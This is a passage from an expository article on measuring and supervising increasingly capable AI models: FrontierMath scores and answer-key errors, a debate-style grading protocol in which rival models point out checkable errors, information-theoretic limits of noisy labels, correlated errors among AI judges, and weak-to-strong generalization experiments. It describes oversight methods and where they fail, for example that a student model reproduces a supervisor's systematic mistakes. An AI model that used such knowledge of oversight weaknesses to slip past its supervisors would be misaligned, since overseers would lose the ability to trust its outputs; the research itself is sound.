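| Late 2024 | best at launch | 2% | not yet written | *Calabi-Yau at 50* |
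| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 40.7% | 31.3% | Marro and colleagues |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable | – | 90% | *Calabi-Yau at 50* |
| September 2026 | not named | 94% (probably) | – | Todd |
| 2026, at its launch | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | OpenAI |

The December figures come from *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. The 94% comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He doesn't say which tier the 94% refers to, but it is most likely Tiers 1–3. He gives 40% for the end of 2025, which fits GPT-5.2 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 but not its 31.3% on Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also uses 40.7% for that date.

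OpenAI has had access to much of FrontierMath, so its models may do well because they have seen the material. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the company had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 and their solutions. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. The two differences were in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant.

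*Calabi-Yau at 50* goes too far in concluding that AI can now solve a generic, well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time, because the author of every Tier 4 problem already knew the answer, which is not true of most research. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 problems left by Paul Erdős that were still unsolved when the specialist Thomas Bloom picked them for their importance and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the fixed budget, and four other models solved none. The models also had to write their proofs in a form that a program can check, which made the test harder than the mathematics alone.

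The human baseline on FrontierMath depends on whether teams are scored separately or together. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. The model o4-mini beat the average team but did worse than all the teams combined, where a question counted as solved if any team solved it. Because specialists know different things, a model can outperform every individual mathematician long before it outperforms the profession as a whole.

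### Errors in the answer keys

Experts wrote and vetted all the problems in FrontierMath, but in June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 and removed five. Of the 50 in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

Some errors leave the stored answer correct. According to systems-analysis.ru, the update changed problem statements as well as the procedures for evaluating answers. If a question leaves out an assumption, a reader who guesses what the author meant may still reach the intended answer. A wrong stored answer does more damage, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

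The corrections also complicate the comparison between December 2025 and September 2026. At one extreme, the errors made no difference, and GPT-5.2 Pro could solve only 41% of Tiers 1–3. At the other, it got no credit on any of the 128 faulty problems, so its 122 or so correct answers all came from the 172 sound ones, and it was solving 71% of those. The rise to 94% is therefore between 23 and 53 points. Progress was fast either way, but part of the rise may be due to Epoch AI's corrections.

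Other expert-written tests also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, including mathematics. Reviewers could confirm only 668 of them as written. They revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors.

A few wrong answers in the answer key hardly affect the result when a model scores 10%. When it scores 94%, a 6% error rate in the key could account for every remaining "mistake". These errors do more harm in training, because the reward penalises the model for correct answers that differ from the expert's wrong ones.

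### When people can no longer set the test

Marro and colleagues ask what happens if this continues. They use the name *post-comprehension regime* for a stage at which the usual way of making benchmarks no longer measures progress, because at least one of four conditions holds:

1. People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier.
2. Nobody has trustworthy answers, because people cannot practically check the answer that a model proposes.
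3. People cannot grade whole answers.
4. Difficulty ratings lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Mathematicians can still write questions that the models cannot solve, provided they don't need to know the answers themselves. In May 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, five hundred mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities to propose open problems for what they informally call Tier 5. About fifty were included in the collection. By the autumn AI had solved five without help, and people working with AI had solved another five. Because there is no stored answer to compare with, somebody has to judge each solution. Epoch AI calls checking a proof written in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive", so for the Erdős problems it required proofs that a program can check.

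Ratings made in advance have not been much of a guide to which problems models would solve either. The proposers and referees of the Tier 5 problems sorted them by importance. By the autumn, models had solved 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 that would give a "solid result", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". These counts are small, and importance is not the same as difficulty, but they don't suggest that models were less likely to solve the more important problems. Authors can also misjudge difficulty because of work they haven't read. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

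### Pointing to a specific error

Marro and colleagues propose a way to grade answers without an answer key. Confirming that a 50-page proof is valid may be hopeless, but a competent reader can often check whether a particular step fails if someone points to it. They therefore count an answer as correct if no rival model can point to a specific error in it that is confirmed when checked.

One model writes a question and answers it. The other models try to find a fault in the question or the answer, and a single upheld objection discards the question. Otherwise, each of the other models answers it in turn. The model that wrote the question must either accept each answer or name its fault and supply a *witness*, meaning something a judge can check without reading the rest, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a mistake in one line of algebra. An answer also loses if it skips too much to be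 checked. The two models may debate the charge for up to five turns each, and then a panel of other models votes. If the vote is not unanimous, people decide.

Marro and colleagues ran this with eight models, ranging in strength from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions and answered one another's, which gave 2,464 pairs of a question and a rival's answer. Of these, 1,897 passed the checks on the questions. People with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science had to decide 61 disputes in the main run and 186 including preliminary experiments. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip disputes outside their competence. The work took about 90 hours, or about half an hour per dispute if that covers all 186.

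The researchers estimated each model's strength and each question's difficulty from the wins and losses, so nobody had to rate the questions in advance. A model of strength β answers a question of difficulty θ correctly with probability σ(β − θ), where σ is the same function that RLHF uses to turn a difference in reward into a preference probability.

The rankings were stable. The researchers fitted the strengths on part of the questions and predicted the winners on the rest. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The order of the models also resembled their order on three human-written competition tests, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 means the same order. When any one of the eight models replaced the people as final judge, the correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.98, even with GPT-3.5, which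 was by far the worst at answering.

This last result is less impressive than it looks, because people had settled only 44 disputes about answers, about 2% of the 1,897 outcomes. If the substitutes decided only those cases, the ranking could hardly have changed. A better sign is that the models were much more alike as critics than as solvers. With the later GPT-5.4 as the standard of truth, the models' verdicts on alleged errors were right 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of questions they answered correctly ranged from 16% to 99%. Judging an alleged error does seem to be a good deal easier than avoiding one, as DeepSeek also found with its meta-verifier.

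The experiment did not reach the stage it was designed for. The sample questions that the researchers print are mostly exercises from university courses, such as finding the genus of a given curve, which a mathematician could grade in the usual way. The weak judges stand in for people facing much stronger models, but it is unknown whether people would do as well with a dispute at the edge of research. An answer can also survive every critic and still be wrong. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The figure was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. Strong models might contradict each other less because they make fewer mistakes or because they make the same ones, and the contradiction rate does not distinguish between these explanations.

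## How much information an imperfect label carries

Experts made errors in many of the FrontierMath problems, and the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT often disagreed with one another. Developers train on imperfect labels anyway. A model can gain from its training signal only the information the signal carries, which leads to the objection that it can't become better than its labels. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one thing reveals about another, makes this limit exact. The exact limit holds, but it rules out much less than it seems to.

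### A label as a noisy channel

Suppose a supervisor answers yes/no questions and gets each one wrong with probability η, at random. The labels then behave like a faulty telegraph line that flips some of the symbols passing through it, which engineers call a noisy channel. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a perfect label carries one bit of information. A label from this supervisor carries

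1 − H(η) bits, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η).

H is the *binary entropy*, which measures the uncertainty that the supervisor's errors leave. H is 0 if the supervisor never errs, so the label carries the whole bit, and it rises to 1 if η is one half, when the label is no more informative than a coin toss.

| Supervisor's accuracy | η | Bits per label | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels |
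|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.03 | 25 |

The information in a label falls much faster than the supervisor's accuracy. Labels from a supervisor who is right 60% of the time carry less than a sixth as much information as labels from one who is right 75% of the time.

The last column comes from a classical result in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). The paper's example is a customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller and tell the official who is a smuggler, but they sometimes miss hidden goods or blame an innocent person. The official has a list of N possible rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of the inspectors' verdicts.

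A rule that is really wrong about a fraction d of travellers will disagree with the verdicts in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the inspectors are right, which happens with probability d(1 − η), or the rule is right and the inspectors are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − d)η. Together these come to

η + d(1 − 2η).

For the correct rule, d is 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the verdicts. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees with more of them. Random errors therefore change how often each rule disagrees with the verdicts, but not how the rules rank. This is why Rodriguez Dominguez's formal argument for a ceiling fails when labellers err at random.

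The errors shrink the differences between rules. With perfect labels, a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers disagrees with 10% of the verdicts, and the correct rule with none. With inspectors who are right 60% of the time, the figures are 42% and 40%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 2 because the errors multiply it by 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a gap by counting grows as one over the square of the gap, which gives the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² in the table.

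Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states the full bound. To find a rule with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) labels.

Angluin and Laird's customs office wants to be 98% sure of getting a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. If there are 1,000 rules to choose from, the formula gives about 900 travellers when the inspectors are right 90% of the time, 2,300 at 75% and 14,400 at 60%. Fewer would be enough, since Laird later improved the bound. The number of travellers grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so choosing among a million rules would take only 60% more travellers than choosing among a thousand.

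Under the formula, the official can become more accurate than the inspectors. Inspectors who are right 60% of the time can train an official who is right 80% of the time, or 99% if they search enough travellers.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Majority voting has the same effect without any learning. If 25 people answer a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. With 101 people it is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Developers seldom buy 25 labels for one question, but a model that treats similar questions alike can get much the same benefit from one label on each of 25 such questions.

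The theorem requires voters to make their mistakes independently. Suppose that all voters make the same mistake on 20% of questions, and that on the rest each voter is independently right 75% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of 25 is right on just under 80% of questions, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 80%.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences make voters less reliable but leave each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. The average accuracy of a group of supervisors is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model trained on their labels can become. It is more useful to know how many questions most of them get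 wrong.

Angluin and Laird give an example in which learning fails for the same reason. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 60% of a rare kind of case, which makes up a tenth of the examples, and 48% of the common kind. The supervisor is still wrong less than half the time overall, but the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that gets only the rare cases wrong disagrees with 47.2%. A learner with unlimited labels would choose the wrong rule. This cannot happen if the error rate stays below one half on every question, even if it varies between questions. Diochnos considers such variation more realistic than a constant rate, because experts find some cases harder than others.

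Most measurements of shared mistakes concern AI models, which matter here because developers increasingly use them as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, where independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independence predicts fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent votes,

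k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. The ten judges that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), researchers had models predict how individual people would vote, and Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. DeepSeek had one model judge each pair of answers four times, with the two answers in random order. This could cancel out a preference for whichever answer came first, but probably not much else.

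Better ways of combining votes recover little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their individual error patterns, but closed at most 11% of the gap between 72% and 94%, and at most 11% of the corresponding gaps on three other datasets. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models are equally accurate and their errors equally correlated, even the best possible rule for combining their answers leaves some error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers a majority vote among an unlimited number of judges who are each right 80% of the time. Given the correlations found between models, the vote would still make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single judge, so its accuracy would be between 82% and 96%.

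A majority vote among models can miss the right answer even when some of them have it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli defines the correct answer as the majority opinion of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out the errors that do the most harm in training.

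The same difficulty affects the data in *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), on doctors who grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Two doctors gave the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. A doctor who contradicts an earlier grade has made at least one mistake that more labels could average out. A panel of different doctors would also even out some of their personal habits. But if every doctor misreads a sign in the same way, the misreading makes them agree more, and these figures don't show it.

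Finding a mistake that supervisors share requires some labels better than their own. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a related proof that unlabelled data cannot reveal how useful a weak supervisor will be, because that depends on which of the supervisor's errors the trained model learns. The proof covers only a simple kind of learner, and the experiments use synthetic data. The recommendation to use trusted examples is hard to follow at the frontier of a field because, as Leike pointed out, there is nobody more expert to provide the labels.

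### Digits with mostly wrong labels

Guan and colleagues tested whether label quality limits a network, using 70,000 small images of handwritten digits whose correct labels are known. They replaced a random share of the training labels with one of the other nine digits. Because they did this only once, before training, the network couldn't average out an error by seeing the same image again with a new label. They measured what share of 10,000 new images the network misread.

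| Wrong labels in training | Network's error on new images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

In the last row, a supervisor who is wrong four times out of five trained a network that is right more than nine times out of ten. This works because the errors are spread evenly over the other labels. Images of a 7 are labeled 7 only 20% of the time, but they get each of the other labels only about 9% of the time, so 7 is still their most common label. Below some level of label reliability, the network stopped learning the digits and its error rose steeply.

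They also calculated how much information an unreliable label carries. A correct label that distinguishes ten equally likely digits carries 2.3 nats (a unit like the bit, but with natural logarithms). A label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044 nats, about 2% as much. The 60,000 labels should therefore carry as much information as about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice a network trained on about 1,000 correct labels performed equally well. For random errors, then, the amount of information in bad labels predicts their value for training quite well.

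The result depends on the errors being random. If the supervisor had labelled 60% of the 7s as 1s and every other image correctly, the labels would be much more accurate than those in the last row of the table, but the network would learn to classify 7s as 1s. Training on more images labelled this way would only make it more confident in that error.

Real doctors' mistakes are less regular than this, so Guan and colleagues also trained networks on about 126,000 retinal photographs graded by 54 eye doctors, and tested them against the consensus of three specialists. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong 23.8% of the time on a five-point scale. A network that learned to predict each doctor's grades separately, then averaged the predictions, was wrong 21.9% of the time. Giving more weight to the more reliable doctors reduced the error rate to 20.6%. Averaging the opinions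 before training had discarded useful information about who gave which grade.

### A chess player better than its teachers

In a 2023 essay, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham asked whether human performance is a ceiling for AI trained to imitate people. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess. The researchers trained three 50-million-parameter models on games from the chess site Lichess, one using only players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The models read the moves as text and learned to predict the next character. Their training data did not include the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

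A setting called *temperature* determines how a model chooses among possible moves. At temperature 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts the players in its data would. Near temperature 0, it always plays the move it considers most likely. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1000 would score less than 10% against an opponent rated 1500.

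Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which reproduces the mixture of its sources exactly cannot beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Picking the most likely move instead amounts to a majority vote among the players. Weak players make different blunders, so a sensible move often gets the most votes. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model favor its most likely moves, raised the rate at which the model trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The improvement came mostly from a few positions in which a blunder would have done serious damage.

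Again, this works only if the mistakes differ. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In positions that occurred often in the data, the researchers found that moves varied less at each higher cut-off. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player is not a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. This is plausible, though there were only three models, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique.

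As the teachers improved, the gains fell from about 500 points to 200 and then to nothing. This casts doubt on the hope that averaging will make a model better than the best human experts. If strong players mostly share their remaining mistakes, a model that imitates the world's best players might improve on them very little. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

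In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers trained a model on what simulated experts wrote about a large set of invented facts. The facts were about fictional people and places, so the model could not know them from pretraining. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model got more than 80% right.

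Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could overcome shared errors when each expert had a specialty and wrote mostly about what they knew. A model trained on text from enough of these experts was nearly always right, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Most experts did not need to know a given fact, since most of the text about it came from those who did. Ordinary pretraining text is similar in that lawyers write more about law than dentists do, though people also write confidently about things they don't understand.

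In the hardest test, no single expert could answer the questions. For example, one expert might know the town where a person was born, another might know which country that town is in, and the question would be about the person's country of birth. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The model did something none of its teachers could, but its training data contained every fact it needed, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

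### The limit on what training can add

The objection that a model can gain only what its signal carries can now be stated exactly. Let T be the target, meaning whatever the model is supposed to learn, and let L be the labels and D the pretraining data. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X and Y reveal about each other. Training computes the model from D and L, perhaps with some random numbers that have nothing to do with T. Since computing cannot add information about T that its inputs lack,

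I(T; model) ≤ I(T; D) + I(T; L | D).

The last term is the information that the labels provide about the target to someone who already has the pretraining data. The bound therefore depends on the pretraining data as well as the labels. The supervisor's accuracy limits how much each label can add, to at most 1 − H(η) bits for a yes/no label with random errors at rate η, but it does not set the bound because developers can collect more labels.

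Suppose a task consists of 1,000 unrelated yes/no questions, and the pretraining data settles 900 of them, so the model lacks 100 bits. A supervisor who is right 60% of the time would need at least about 3,400 labels to provide them. Without the pretraining data, the model would lack all 1,000 bits and need at least 34,000 labels. The pretrained model has 900 answers before it sees any labels, while its supervisor would get about 600 right.

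Labels also have to identify the task people want the model to do, which can take very little information. Singling out one of 1,024 equally likely tasks takes 10 bits, or at least 345 labels from the same supervisor. If a model has already learned the ability in pretraining, weak labels may be enough to elicit it.

The bound imposes a real limit when supervisors share their mistakes. If their consensus is wrong on a fifth of yes/no questions, and nothing distinguishes those questions from the others, then even unlimited labels provide only 0.28 bits per question. The pretraining data can supply the missing information if it contains the corrections, but the people who wrote it may believe the same falsehoods. Training on existing text and human labels cannot reveal a fact that no text contains and nobody knows, such as whether an untested drug damages the liver, unless it follows from things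 people already know.

This ceiling is higher than the one in the original argument because it depends on what all the text and labels jointly determine, and no individual expert knows all of that. It is also hard to locate, because nobody knows how to measure I(T; D) for trillions of words and a target such as good medical judgement. In 2025, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* still described the information theory of strong models trained by weak ones as largely unexplored. Researchers have proved bounds for specific teacher and student models, but only under simplifying assumptions.

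### When the rules fix the answer

The bound limits information, but a model can also lack an answer because nobody has done the computation. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine the best moves in every position. Labels add no information for a program that has the rules, though they can save it computation. Zhang and colleagues' models learned from weak players and reached a rating of 1500, but a program that plays against itself can find moves that no player ever showed it. Similarly, the axioms and rules of logic determine which formal proofs are valid, so a computer can search for a proof that no person has written and check it without a label.

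A learner may have enough information and still be unable to use it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete, even for simple rules that require every condition on a list to hold. No known method solves all such problems quickly. The customs official's 14,400 verdicts might be enough to identify a good rule that the official has no practical way to find. For some families of rules, Angluin and Laird also found a fast method that looks for a good enough rule instead of the one with the fewest disagreements.

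Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Reverse Supervision at Scale* that faster computers help less when no rules determine the correct answer. A developer with a few trusted labels and many unlabelled examples could try every possible way of labelling those examples, train a model on each version and keep the model that does best on the trusted examples. But n yes/no examples can be labelled in 2ⁿ ways, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 examples. A computer a million times faster would still take as long as the original computer would take to try 10²⁴ of them.

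This plan would fail even on an infinitely fast computer, because the labels carry too little information. If the developer has 20 trusted labels, a model can score anywhere from 0 to 20, so huge numbers of the 10³⁰ versions would tie for the top score, and the data would not show which of them was right. In chess or formal proof, a program can break such ties by using the rules to score as many attempts as the developer likes.

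## Experiments with weak models supervising strong ones

A pretrained model may need very little information from its labels, so in principle a weak supervisor could bring out an ability much better than its own. Burns and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice. They published in December 2023 and their largest model was GPT-4, so their scores are now out of date, but most of the work of 2025 and 2026 builds on their experimental design and measure of success.

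### How the experiment works

Nobody can yet measure how well people supervise a model that is better than every human, because nobody would have the correct answers to compare with. Burns and colleagues instead studied tasks with known answers and used a small model in place of the human supervisor. For each task they took four steps.

1. They split the examples in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the correct labels for the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
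2. The weak supervisor labelled the second half. On tasks with two possible answers, each label was a probability, such as 70% for "yes".
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the *student*, on the weak supervisor's labels alone.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

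The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows where the student ends up between its supervisor and the ceiling:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

One of the smaller experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise DINO, a newer and much better vision model. AlexNet correctly named the object in 56.6% of new photographs. A simple classifier trained on top of DINO scored 74.9% when trained with correct labels and 64.2% when trained with AlexNet's labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42.

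A smaller version of DINO scored only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%, so its PGR was 0.58. The less accurate student therefore had the higher PGR. PGR is also uninformative when the ceiling is only a point or two above the supervisor, because a tiny change in accuracy then changes it a lot.

### The results of 2023

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The tasks were 22 language tasks (such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct), chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

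| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | over 0.2 with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | confidence loss: nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 0.4 when the two models were close in size | intermediate model sizes |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | extra training on the text of the conversations: 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

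Students outperformed their supervisors in almost all cases, but the results differed across the three tasks. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it in chess. Some chess students trained by very weak supervisors even solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no fine-tuning.

The reward modelling result matters most for supervision-limited training because it comes from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A PGR of 0.1 means that a reward model trained on weak judgements is little better than the weak judge. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

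The good results on language tasks may come largely from pretraining. GPT-4's pretraining text very likely contained science questions much like those in the tests. The largest models also did about as well with five weakly labeled examples in the prompt as with plain fine-tuning, and five examples, some of them mislabeled, are too few to teach a task from scratch.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic about superhuman abilities, which no text demonstrates. They respond with their experiment on photographs. DINO learned from images without any labels, so it had never seen the classification task, yet it still recovered about half of the gap. Weak labels can therefore elicit an ability that pretraining never demonstrated. But people can recognise the objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels would elicit an ability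 people lack. Some pretraining does seem to be essential. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the gain appears when pretraining has brought the student close enough to a solution, and that it then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias.

Another test gives more direct evidence of elicitation. Burns and colleagues froze a large model and trained a simple classifier on its activations, using correct labels. The classifier was right 72% of the time on average. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Training on faulty labels made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations.

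### Relying on the student's own answers

Plain fine-tuning pushes the student to reproduce all of the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. The *confidence loss* counteracts this by mixing the student's own answer into the label it trains on:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 30%. The alternative gives weight α to the student's own answer, rounded to 100%. For the largest students α is 0.75, so the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%, which is close to the student's 90%. This weight starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, presumably so that the student learns the task from the weak labels before its own answers count.

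With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped little, and sometimes hurt, when the two models were close in size. The rounding also relies on knowing in advance how the correct answers are distributed. Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets evenly, so they set the threshold to make exactly half of the student's answers "yes". They say the trick is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

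The confidence loss reinforces the answers the student already tends to give, which can lower accuracy when those answers are wrong. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found this when GPT-2 supervised a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, GPT-2 was right 64.9% of the time and the student trained with the confidence loss only 62.2%, for a PGR of −0.11.

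One proposed method trains the student on its own answers only where they are likely to be right. The student first learns to estimate the probability that it will answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, its own answer becomes the label. Otherwise it trains on the weak model's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

| Supervisor | Test | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
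|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | science questions | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | reading with common sense | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | science questions | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | reading with common sense | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method did better in all six cases, but the student learns to estimate its own accuracy from another dataset with correct labels. Lang and colleagues report that the estimates carry over to other subjects and to harder questions. A developer using the method on a superhuman model would have to assume that they also carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

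### When to stop, and smaller steps

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues found that the student often improved at first and then got worse within the first pass through the training data. It seems to have learned the task early and the supervisor's mistakes later. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which the developer of a superhuman model would not have. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of the gain on the language tasks.

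In the chess experiments, the PGR was high when the gap between models was small and low when it was large, which suggested another remedy. In *bootstrapping*, the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger one. With two intermediate sizes, the final student's accuracy kept rising with its size, whereas under direct supervision it had levelled off. People might supervise superhuman models in the same way, by training a model slightly better than themselves and having that model train the next. But bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where the PGR had not fallen as the gap grew.

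### Mistakes that are easy to copy

It is not obvious why students outperform their supervisors. With unlimited examples and enough training, a student should learn to predict its supervisor's labels exactly, including the mistakes, so the PGR should be 0. The gain therefore comes from students not copying those labels exactly. Larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they have more capacity to do so.

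Burns and colleagues used artificial supervisors on the science questions to test how the type of supervisor error affects the student. One supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it perfectly, and the student hardly improved on it. In another test, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were just as inaccurate as that supervisor's, and the student did far better than the labels. When they added random errors to the first supervisor's labels, the student recovered to about that supervisor's original accuracy. Training had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

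Small models' mistakes may not resemble people's, which casts doubt on the comparison with human supervisors. A tired expert and a small language model can have the same error rate but be wrong about different questions. In tests where supervisors had equal accuracy but different artificial error patterns, the students' results varied widely. For instance, when the supervisor was wrong on the longest questions, the student quickly learned that error pattern.

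The other doubt about imitation is that a future model pretrained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas today's models have had no such practice at predicting GPT-2. To see what happens when imitation is trivial, Burns and colleagues added the weak label to the question as a remark such as "I think this is correct." The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

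They concede that their main results may be inflated for this reason, but point out that the confidence loss helped on several tasks even in this extreme test. The average with it was 0.046, with a margin of error of 0.108, so it could easily be zero. They also suggest having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest available models to see whether the results look similar, which would address both doubts.

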